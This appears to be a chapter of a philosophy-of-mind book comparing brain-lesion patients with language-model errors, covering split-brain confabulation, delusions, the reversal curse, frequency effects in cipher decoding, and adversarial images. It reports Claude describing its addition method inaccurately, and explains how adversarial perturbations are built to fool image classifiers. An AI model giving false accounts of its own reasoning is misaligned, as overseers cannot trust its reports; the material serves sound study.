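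## Brain lesions

Norman's driver finds out that he has forgotten the fish as soon as he gets home, but brain damage can cause errors that last for years, and some patients deny that anything is wrong. Their families and doctors still describe them as having beliefs and desires, but learn to make exceptions that depend on what the damage has affected.

### Split-brain patients

The two hemispheres of the brain communicate mainly through a band of fibres called the corpus callosum. Since the 1940s, surgeons have sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy so that seizures spread less easily between the hemispheres. When someone looks straight ahead, each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the scene. Each also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. After the operation, a patient may therefore say that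 nothing appeared on the left of a screen, yet use the left hand to pick out the object that appeared there.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues showed a patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked the patient to choose related pictures. The patient's right hand chose a chicken and the left hand chose a shovel. When the researchers asked why, the patient said that the claw went with the chicken and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that the patient could have said "I don't know". The patient's explanation was a confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour, given without awareness that it is made up.

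An observer who hadn't seen the snow scene would probably have accepted the patient's explanation. But that explanation implies that the patient would have chosen the shovel whatever picture appeared on the left, so we reject it. We still say that the patient saw the claw, knew what shovels are for and was trying to follow the instructions. It is harder to say whether the patient knew about the snow. The snow influenced the left hand's choice but not the spoken answer, so we get some of the behaviour wrong whether we say the patient knew or didn't know. We can predict more by saying that the right hemisphere registered the snow and the left one didn't, but then we are describing parts of a person.

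### One person or two?

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers on both sides of the debate about these patients, report that the patients usually behave normally in company and say that they feel unchanged. Nobody has systematically observed their daily lives, but the ordinary description of each patient as one person seems to work well there.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split Brain*, concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides a patient's perception but does not create two conscious perceivers. In the laboratory, they tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Both could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and were much better than chance at saying where and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even on trials where they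 felt confident. However, they could not compare something on the left with something on the right.

Gazzaniga and others disagree. In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) suggest that the patients had spent years learning to pass information between the hemispheres through tiny eye or face movements (cross-cueing). A patient known as LB could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on the left, but took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one number stood out. Each hemisphere can also control the hand on its own side to some extent. When another patient saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog, but never a hot dog. Volz and colleagues also note that Pinto and colleagues didn't report how long the patients took to answer aloud, which might have revealed cross-cueing.

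A newer group of patients fits the older picture better. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The researchers blindfolded one patient, TJ, and touched her fingers. She located all 26 touches when she answered with the same hand, but only 4 of 30 when she answered with the other, which is no better than guessing. Yet when they put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there. In another test, TJ couldn't arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and said that something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Many of the tests had very few trials, and some results were unclear. Another patient named three of five objects held in the left hand, which Bekir and colleagues counted as chance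 performance.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet show whether these patients have one consciousness or two. They suggest asking a patient to choose silently among four options by imagining something different for each, and using a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree a quarter of the time, and would have about a one in a million chance of agreeing ten times in a row. Agreement would be less informative if the patient had a favourite option, since two separate agents with the same past might well share it. De Haan and colleagues also mention that the number of conscious agents in such a patient might not be a whole number.

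We can tell when to trust the ordinary description without settling this. It fails when information reaches one hemisphere and the answer must come from the other, but it works for nearly everything else. So we can treat TJ's reports about her left hand as unreliable without doubting what she says about her breakfast.

But anatomy alone doesn't show exactly where the description will fail. In a fourth patient, BT, the surgeons had left about a centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum intact. Bekir and colleagues expected BT to be able to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with the two hands. Six years after the operation, he passed every test. Perhaps his brain had reorganised itself around the remaining fibres.

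### The burning house

In neglect, which often follows damage to the right hemisphere, people fail to notice things on their left even when they are free to turn their heads and eyes. In 1988, John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a patient known as P.S. two drawings of a house, one with flames on its left side. P.S. said the drawings were identical, but when they asked which house she would prefer to live in, she reliably chose the one that wasn't burning.

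*Burning houses revisited* (Moore, Hobden and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that P.S. unconsciously knew about the fire. The study tested 54 people who had had strokes, 21 of them with neglect, and also used drawings of houses with shading in place of flames. By the criteria the researchers had set in advance, only one person reliably preferred the plain house while saying that the two were the same, and that person didn't have neglect. Looser criteria added five more, one of whom had neglect. All six avoided the shaded houses much as they avoided the burning ones.

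So their preference probably had nothing to do with fire, and some of it may have been luck. If 5% of people with no real preference pass a test by chance, two or three in a group of 54 will pass, though not all of them will also call the houses identical. The results can't show what happened in P.S., but they make "she preferred the drawing with nothing added" a safer description than "she wanted to avoid the fire".

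We can still say that P.S. understood the question and wouldn't want to live in a burning house. Whether she noticed any difference between the drawings is unclear, because her choices suggest she did, although she said they were the same. We no longer say that she chose one house because the other was on fire. We would still expect her to notice flames on her right and say so. Some patients give reasons for choosing between houses that they call identical. Manning and Kartsounis suggest that these confabulations reflect how much of the left side a patient has registered without being aware of it.

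### Impostors and paralysed arms

A man with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, such as his wife. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) describe a theory, developed by Max Coltheart and others, that delusions result from two separate faults. The first gives the patient a strange experience. The usual suggestion is that the man recognises his wife's face without the normal feeling of familiarity. The second fault leads him to accept an absurd explanation of the experience.

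The theory needs the second fault because other people have had the first without becoming deluded. McKay and Dennett describe two patients who took their own reflections for strangers. One had trouble recognising faces and the other had trouble understanding mirrors, but other people have had each of these problems without developing the delusion.

Some made-up numbers show why a strange experience isn't enough. Suppose the odds against an impostor having replaced your wife are a million to one, and the missing feeling of familiarity is 1,000 times as likely with an impostor as with your wife. By Bayes' rule, the odds against an impostor are still 1,000 to one. But someone who ignored how unlikely impostors are, and considered only how well each explanation fits the experience, would put the odds at 1,000 to one in favour. McKay and colleagues have suggested that some delusions arise from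 giving new evidence too much weight in this way. They suggest that denial of paralysis may involve the opposite error, in which a stroke patient says a paralysed arm works because a lifelong belief outweighs what the patient can now see and feel.

Argument rarely changes a deluded patient's mind. But people with delusions often don't act as their words lead us to expect. McKay and Dennett note that Capgras patients rarely report the missing person to the police, and that people who claim to be Napoleon seldom issue orders to their troops. Some patients do act on their delusions, sometimes violently. Failing to call the police is also weak evidence on its own that a patient doesn't believe what he says, since he may think nobody would believe him.

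Suppose a man with Capgras delusion says that his wife is an impostor but eats breakfast with her as usual. Most attributions of belief and knowledge still apply to him. He knows where he lives, what an impostor is and what his wife looks like. We can still predict what he will say about her and how he will respond to evidence by attributing to him the belief that she is an impostor, but we no longer predict that he will search for his real wife or grieve for her. There may be no definite answer to whether he believes that his real wife is somewhere else.

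### Are delusions beliefs?

Philosophers and psychiatrists disagree about whether to call such a state a belief. Donald Davidson argued that we can understand someone as having beliefs only against a background of rationality, because each belief gets its content from its connections with others. On this view, if a man says that his wife has been replaced but draws none of the obvious conclusions, it is unclear what he believes, or whether he believes it. We can still treat him as a believer despite doubts about this one belief, because most of his other beliefs fit together.

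Lisa Bortolotti, in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), replies that ordinary beliefs also fail Davidson's test. People hold inconsistent opinions, keep superstitions despite contrary evidence and don't always act on what they claim to think, as when someone who believes that smoking will kill them lights another cigarette. If we call these states beliefs, Bortolotti argues, irrationality is no reason to deny that delusions are beliefs. Like Cappelen and Dever's argument from human error, her argument answers an objection but doesn't show that any particular patient has the belief.

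The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers thought that schizophrenic delusions were impossible to understand. German Berrios called the patients' statements empty speech acts, which express no belief. This is hard to reconcile with patients who attack the supposed impostor, since empty words would give them no reason to. Gregory Currie suggests that the patient imagines something and mistakes the imagining for a belief. His account predicts the breakfasts better than the attacks, although people can be frightened by things they only imagine.

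McKay and Dennett discuss a state that looks like the reverse of the Capgras patient's. Someone who steps onto the glass floor of the Grand Canyon Skywalk may tremble while sincerely saying that it is safe. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the state that causes the trembling an "alief", an automatic response that conflicts with what the person believes. We take the visitor's words as the better guide to her belief because they fit her decision to buy a ticket and walk onto the glass. The Capgras patient's words often fit his other behaviour less well. Whether "belief" is the right word may therefore depend on the patient. It seems right for one who changes the locks, but if a patient only repeats the claim to his doctor, Currie's description may predict his behaviour equally well.

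### When observers give up

Severe dementia can make observers stop attributing a belief that the patient still states. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich described Mrs T, who had been deeply affected in her youth by the assassination of President McKinley. As she aged, she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, she still answered that McKinley had been assassinated when asked what had happened to him, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination was. Stich thought most people would deny that she still believed McKinley had been assassinated.

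Observers stop attributing the belief to Mrs T because nothing else she says or does depends on it, not because she made too many errors. Her answer was true. A man with Capgras delusion says falsely that his wife is an impostor, but he can answer questions about what an impostor is and how this one differs from his wife. In dementia, such connections fail gradually and across many subjects, so there may be no particular day when a patient stops believing something. Relatives may go on saying that a patient is thirsty, frightened or glad of company long after they have stopped saying what she thinks about politics.

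A language model that generates the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" can usually also answer whether he is dead, who shot him and who became president next. That doesn't prove that it believes any of this, but its failures differ from Mrs T's because they occur in a system that can usually answer related questions.

### A model that misreports its own method

In the closest language-model counterpart to the chicken-shed explanation, the model got the answer right but described its method wrongly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers traced the computation inside Claude as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes, one that estimated roughly how large the sum was and another that worked out its last digit exactly. If the first route puts the sum in the nineties and the second finds that it ends in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15, the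 answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own way. Like Gazzaniga's patient, it gave a plausible explanation that didn't match what had produced the answer. The comparison is imperfect because the patient gave a false reason for choosing the shovel, whereas the school method does show that the answer is 95. "How did you do that?" can also be a request for a method that the listener could use. We wouldn't usually call it a symptom if a person recalled from memory that 7 × 8 = 56 and then explained it as seven groups of eight.

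The false description matters more when someone uses it to predict errors. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) studied four models that write the digits of a sum from left to right. Choosing each digit requires predicting whether the digits to its right will produce a carry, and these models looked only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, for example, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so a model that looks only at the tens predicts no carry and starts its answer with 3. But 7 + 5 produces a carry, which brings the tens to 10 and makes the answer 402. The models made their errors in just such cases. Someone who believed that they added from the right, as children learn to, would not expect these sums to be especially hard.

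Other models use less familiar methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a kind of spiral, and proposed that they add two numbers by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock face. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers and can handle questions such as which month comes six months after August. These mechanisms explain how the models get their answers, but we can still say that a model is trying to add. As with the shovel, we reject only its account of how it did so.

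### Disabling part of a model

Researchers can also produce something like a lesion by suppressing part of a model's internal activity. When Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", Anthropic's researchers found that it had planned to end with "rabbit" before it began the line. When they suppressed that concept partway through, Claude lost the word from its plan but still completed the rhyme, with a different line ending in "habit".

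Another of their experiments comes closer to the patient who didn't say "I don't know". By default, a circuit in Claude leads it to say that it can't answer, and another set of features switches that circuit off when Claude recognises a well-known name. When asked which sport Michael Batkin played, a name it did not recognise, Claude normally said that it didn't know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, or suppressed those for an unknown name, Claude fairly consistently gave the confident but false answer that he played chess. We know exactly what had changed in Claude between the two answers.

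These interventions resemble lesions more closely than the addition case does, because the researchers could compare the same model before and after. To show a selective deficit as a neurologist would, they would also have to test unrelated abilities. Ideally, disabling one part would impair arithmetic but not reading, and disabling another would do the reverse. Without these tests, the researchers might have made the model worse at everything and noticed only the failure they were looking for.

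### Broken, or built that way?

Surgery made the split-brain patient different from most people and from their earlier self, but nobody damaged Claude before it misdescribed its addition. This difference matters because, as McKay and Dennett point out, an error can come from a breakdown or from normal working. They imagine a program that solves physics problems with Newton's laws. If a glitch makes it give the wrong answer about a falling apple, it has malfunctioned. If it gives the wrong answer about an apple travelling close to the speed of light, it may be working as its designer intended, since Newton's laws don't hold at that speed. But if the designer meant it to solve every physics problem, the second error is a fault too.

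The size of an error doesn't show whether it is a malfunction. In another of their examples, an expensive watch that loses ten seconds a day is faulty if its maker promised better, while a cheap watch that loses a minute a day may be working properly, even though it keeps worse time. Similarly, a patient with a brain lesion may be far more predictable as a believer than a language model that is working perfectly.

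Evolution has no intentions, so McKay and Dennett use the philosopher Ruth Millikan's definition of a system's proper function as what it did in the past that explains why it exists. A short-sighted person's eyes have stopped working properly, but eyes that see a straight stick as bent in water are working as they always have. Claude's description of how it adds numbers is more like the second case, because training rewarded Claude for reproducing the explanations people write, and it reproduced one. The description is faulty only by the standard of a developer or user who wanted an accurate report of what happened inside the model.

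The human cases are therefore a poor precedent for excusing a model's error as damage to an otherwise healthy believer. We can excuse TJ's report about her left hand partly because we know how she would have answered with an intact brain. When an intact model gives an odd answer, we have no healthier version to compare it with, except perhaps an earlier or later model, which is a different system.

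But observers of brain damage also know roughly which questions will go wrong, so they can withdraw a few attributions and keep the rest. This doesn't require a healthy norm, and researchers can sometimes do the same for an intact model. A user of the four models that looked one digit ahead can distrust long carries and trust most other sums. By contrast, Marks and colleagues could only guess why Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about 3 + 5, so a user who has seen that error doesn't know which other sums to check.

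## Model errors that follow the frequency of text

When Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8, the error looked arbitrary, and critics often call model errors arbitrary. They could mean that nothing caused the error, which is hard to believe of a computer program. They could also mean that the error makes no sense from the point of view of whoever made it, or that it fits no pattern an observer could learn, so nobody can tell when to expect another.

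Human illusions have causes, and they are regular enough that anyone can draw one that will fool almost everybody. They make only partial sense from the viewer's own point of view. Before she measures the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure, she has good reason to trust her eyes. Once she has measured them, she has no reason for one line to still look longer, even if the illusion began as a good guess. By then, though, the illusion no longer affects what she believes.

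### A cipher that is harder when the message is unusual

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) provides the best evidence that model errors follow a pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tried to predict the errors from the way developers train models. They reasoned that a network trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where how common the answer is ought to make no difference.

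One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". To decode it, you move each letter back by the same number of places, whatever the message is. McCoy and colleagues used a shift of 13, which people in web forums use to hide spoilers. Some of the messages were ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others were grammatical but odd, such as one about dogs climbing a jungle, and the rest were odd sentences with the words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Tokens don't explain this gap the way they explain the "strawberry" error, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a sample of 1,000 words correctly.

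McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. An answer's score is how well it fits the coded message multiplied by how common it is as text, and the best answer has the highest score. If a model decoded perfectly, only one sentence would fit, and its frequency wouldn't matter. With imperfect decoding, several sentences fit to some degree, and the common ones have an advantage. The researchers claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

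In the later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), one message said that people's names were "chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded it as "changed for security reasons". The two words differ by one letter in the cipher, "punagrq" and "punatrq". When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence like this, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. Suppose GPT-4's decoding made "chanted" 20 times as good a fit as "changed", but "changed" was 1,000 times as common in such a sentence. The odds would be 50 to 1 in favour of "changed". If the decoding were precise enough to make "chanted" a million times as good a fit, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 in favour of "chanted".

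This error makes some sense for an agent who is unsure of a letter, since a person reading a smudged note would also choose "changed". It is harder to make sense of GPT-4 answering with Hamlet's "To be or not to be" when asked to decode a message about a doctor of humanities, coded with a shift of 10. Someone who couldn't read the message might guess, but would hardly present Hamlet as the decoded text.

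The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 was right at least half the time with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones in a large collection of web text, and less than 3% of the time with every other shift. Anyone who can count back 13 letters can count back 12, so "GPT-4 knows how to decode shift ciphers" is a poor guide to its answers. We have to make the weaker claim that it can decode three of them. The gang in Cappelen and Dever's example did the same with the safecracker who couldn't open biometric locks. Claude 3 managed some of the rare shifts but did best at 13.

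### Reasoning models

These results are now dated and came from asking models for an answer without any special help. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare text is harder for models than common text, not that models can't handle it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. o1 did much better, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

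Sometimes the effect appeared only in how much o1 wrote. It formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but it used far more text to reason about the second letters, which is a rarer task. This resembles Stroop interference in people much more closely than earlier models' errors did, because the habit slows the response but leaves the answer correct. In other tests, the accuracy gap returned when the task became harder. For example, o1 sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, until every word on the list began with "i". So when a strong model shows no effect of frequency, the test may have been too easy.

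Traces of the cipher pattern were still present in small models in 2026. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave random strings of letters to versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, yet each model consistently favoured some. Since there was no right answer, these preferences aren't errors, and a person who had to guess might well say 13 too. But the models had different favourites, so someone who has learned one model's habits can't assume another model shares them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still misread unusual messages.

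### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which people usually state a fact can matter as much as how often they state it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, correctly naming Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example. When they asked it to name a child of each of the 1,573 parents it had identified, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. These percentages understate the gap, because the second test included only pairs GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the first, and the researchers asked each question in the second test ten times and counted a single right answer as a success.

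GPT-4's developers might have trained it not to reveal people's relatives, but Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry. To control what a model had read, Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts it had learned with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random one when GPT-3 was given the description. Yet GPT-3 could reverse a fact almost every time when the prompt stated it, so it was able to make the inference but hadn't made it during training.

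The likely reason is that training adjusts a network to predict what comes next. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise's mother trains it to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise", but doesn't require it to produce "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on facts in one direction leaves the weights that would store the reversed facts at zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even training on the whole internet doesn't solve the problem because of Zipf's law, which says that a few words are very common and most are rare. A fact about a rarely mentioned person may well appear in only one order.

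*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) offers a partial defence of the models by pointing out that most sentences can't be reversed without changing what they convey. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". Learning sentences in one direction therefore suits the text that models learn from. But this defence doesn't extend to mothers and sons, because we expect someone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother to believe that he is her son.

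### Do people reverse what they learn?

The forum post *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* predicts that people would do badly on the same celebrities, because they too have the information "indexed" under the celebrity and not the parent. This is plausible, since most people need a moment to say which letter comes before Q, and may have to recite part of the alphabet forwards to find out. If someone couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer was but immediately agreed that she was Tom Cruise's mother, we would say that they had failed to recall this from her name, but that they believed it all along. Perhaps we should say the same of GPT-4.

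Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* makes this excuse less convincing. They taught people and three open models an invented ranking of five historical figures by skill at chess. The learners judged statements such as "Einstein is better than Lincoln" true or false, with each pair of names always in the same order. The test also included reversed statements, such as "Lincoln is worse than Einstein". Both names were in the statement, so nobody had to recall one from the other. After fine-tuning, the models got every original statement right but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. People were accurate on both, and averaged 86 to 90% across the whole test, which also included pairs they had never seen together.

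The human scores are somewhat inflated, because Han and McClelland excluded the 18 of 72 people who hadn't learned the original statements well enough. But this can't explain why models failed after learning the statements perfectly. Many of the people said they had worked out a single ranking in their heads without being told to, and these people did best. The models did much better when the statements were in the prompt.

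Other animals may be more like the models than people are. In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people and two monkeys pictures paired with sounds, always in a fixed order, and then scanned their brains for signs of surprise at wrong pairings. The people's brains reacted to wrong pairings in either order, but the monkeys' brains reacted only in the order they had learned. Two monkeys are very few, but the researchers also cite a study of 20 baboons that had learned to match pairs of shapes more than 80% of the time. The baboons' accuracy dropped to 54%, near chance, when the order changed.

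People readily explain a baboon's behaviour by what it believes and wants. So failing to reverse an association doesn't show that a creature has no beliefs, though it does suggest that its beliefs are less connected than ours. The comparison is less helpful to a defender of models because baboons don't make statements. We attribute to GPT-4 a belief about who someone's mother is because it answers in English, and a speaker who names a person's mother is also committed to that person being her child, which the model may fail to say when asked who her child is.

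### Newer attempts to fix reversal

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about facts it had learned in earlier training. This helped a great deal when the model could reach an answer by combining several facts. When it had to reverse a single fact, it did better than chance by generating possible answers and checking each in the direction it had learned, much as people find the letter before Q by reciting the alphabet forwards. But it often checked them wrongly, and it did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

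Changing the original training works better. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. Models trained only to predict the next word had scored near zero at reversing facts about invented celebrities. With hidden-word training, BERT-Large, a small model, reached 86% and a version of Gemma 3 reached 45%. Both fell to zero if the training never hid the name that answered the reversed question.

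Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the improved models had stored each fact once, in a form they could use in both directions. The two directions looked like separate entries. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. It could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated link may exist. This needn't matter to an interpretationist, provided that the model answers in both directions. A realist might say that the model has two beliefs where a person has one, and would expect correcting one to leave the other unchanged.

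### Believable conclusions

People also let plausibility influence tasks where it should make no difference. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. They accept it because the conclusion is true, although the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared people with models on three such tasks: judging whether one statement follows from another, judging syllogisms, and choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Both people and models answered more accurately when the content of the problem supported the logical answer.

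This is the closest human parallel to GPT-4's "changed for security reasons". In both cases, a strict rule determines the answer, but background expectations pull towards a different one. These expectations usually help, because a believable conclusion is more likely to be true and a common sentence is more likely to be what someone wrote.

But people's expectations differ from models' when how often something appears in text doesn't indicate how likely it is. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better at counting 30 words than 29, apparently because the number 30 appears more often in text. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. A person might also find the familiar formula easier, but would have no reason to think that a list of 29 words probably had 30.

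Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations influenced their models more than their human learners. Some models and some people had to learn that Elvis Presley was better at chess than Einstein. This lowered the fine-tuned models' average score from 79% to 73%, and people's from 90% to 86%. The two drops are similar. The human drop was not statistically significant, but that may be only because there were fewer people than model runs. The evidence that models and people differ is stronger on the questions that required linking several pairs.

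### Do people and models fail on the same items?

If models failed on the same items as people, users could anticipate many errors by asking what they would find hard themselves. Comparing accuracy can't test this, because two people may each get 90% right and miss different questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on 82% of the items, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Error consistency is the agreement above this chance level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. If the two people agree on 91% of the items, they are 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their error consistency is 0.5. It would be 0 if their errors were unrelated and 1 if they missed the same items.

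Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied this measure to people and models recognising objects in blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures. They grouped the pictures by how hard people found them, because comparing errors reveals little when people make almost none or are all guessing. People agreed with each other more than with almost every model, and no model came close to the human level overall. Models that learn from captioned pictures, such as CLIP, were the most consistently like people.

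Xu and colleagues also measured how often a person and a model gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On moderately distorted pictures, several models agreed with people almost as often as two people agreed with each other. A distortion can make one object look like another specific object, which misleads both people and models. So the models sometimes resembled people more in which wrong answers they gave than in which pictures they got wrong. However, only four people saw each kind of distortion, and these models sort pictures into 16 categories and don't hold conversations.

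Newer chat models can fail at tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. The models' successes overlapped only weakly, but this is little evidence that each fails in its own way. GPT-5.5 solved nine problems and Fable 5 solved three, so they would probably share none even if each succeeded at random. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 types of problem, and users can allow for a model that always fails at a task more easily than for one that fails half the time.

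### A pattern that users can't easily use

McCoy and colleagues predicted which errors to expect before they tested for them. A defender who blames a model's errors on abnormal conditions should be able to do the same. Because these errors could be predicted, they aren't arbitrary in the sense of having no pattern. Critics can still say that some of them make no sense as the errors of an agent who understands the task. This objection is weak when a model gives "changed" for "chanted", since a careful reader could make that mistake. It is much stronger when a model can decode a shift of 13 but not 12, or learns a statement perfectly and then does no better than chance on its reverse.

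Knowing the pattern of a model's errors also helps only people who can tell when it applies. Someone who asks a model to decode a message doesn't know what the message says, so they can't tell whether it is common text. If they had tried o1 on ordinary sentences, they would have seen it succeed about nine times in ten, with no sign that it would succeed only about half the time on strange ones. The wrong answers are also hard to spot, because they tend to be fluent and plausible. By contrast, the family of the split-brain patient TJ can easily remember not to rely on what she says about objects in her left hand.

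Specialists can turn some of what they know into advice that anyone could follow. A user can re-encode the deciphered answer and compare it with the original, state a fact in the prompt before asking about its reverse, or take more care with an unusual version of a familiar task. McCoy and colleagues' ability to explain the model's mistakes doesn't improve the predictions of a user who relies on the intentional description, unless that user gets such advice. Any improvement from the advice comes from the design stance, so it gives no further support to calling the model a believer. How often users would need the advice depends on how often they ask for something rare, which tests built from deliberately rare examples don't measure.

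## Images altered to fool people and machines

A user might accidentally come across the odd sentences and reversed facts that trip up language models, but someone can also make a model fail deliberately. In image recognition, an attacker can usually find a small change to a correctly classified picture that makes the network misclassify it, and can often choose which wrong answer the network gives. People seem to ignore most such changes. If only machines have this weakness, human illusions are a poor precedent for excusing it, so several groups of researchers have tested whether altered images also affect people.

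### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that a network mislabels, although it labels the original image x correctly and the change δ is no larger than a set bound ε. Researchers often measure δ by the largest change to any single brightness value in the image. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is 8 of the 255 steps between no brightness and full brightness. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in 2013. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes a famous case in which a network classified a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people could not see.

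*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes the effect to the large number of values in an image. A simple classifier might multiply each of a picture's 150,528 colour values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and label the picture "dog" if the total is above zero and "cat" if it is below. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores −5. An attacker shifts every value by 0.004, about one brightness step, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds only 0.00004 to the total, but together they add about 6, which raises the score to +1 and changes the label to "dog". Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.02. In a picture with only 300 values, the best-chosen shifts of this size would add only 0.012.

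Real networks do more than add up weighted values. Attacks that recalculate the best direction after each small step work better than attacks that take one large step. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take this as a sign that simple addition can't fully explain why such attacks work.

### Altered photographs and human viewers

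Because nobody can calculate from a person's brain which changes to a picture would mislead them, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed changes that fooled ten networks at once, whose input was blurred roughly as the human eye would blur it. They showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were as large as 32 brightness steps, enough to be noticeable. To check that the changes did more than degrade the picture, the researchers also flipped each pattern of changes upside down before adding it, which had little effect on networks.

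Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on them than on pictures with the flipped pattern. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an aeroplane a cat or a dog. They chose the animal that the change was aimed at more often than chance.

The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates that, in an experiment of the same design, the altered pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped ones. Even when people could look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they misidentified 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from changes that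 hide the details people need.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why people with time to look are hard to fool. Later stages of human vision send signals back to earlier ones and may correct a first impression, which the ten networks couldn't do. Alternatively, people with time to look may have weaknesses of their own that attacks designed on such networks don't exploit.

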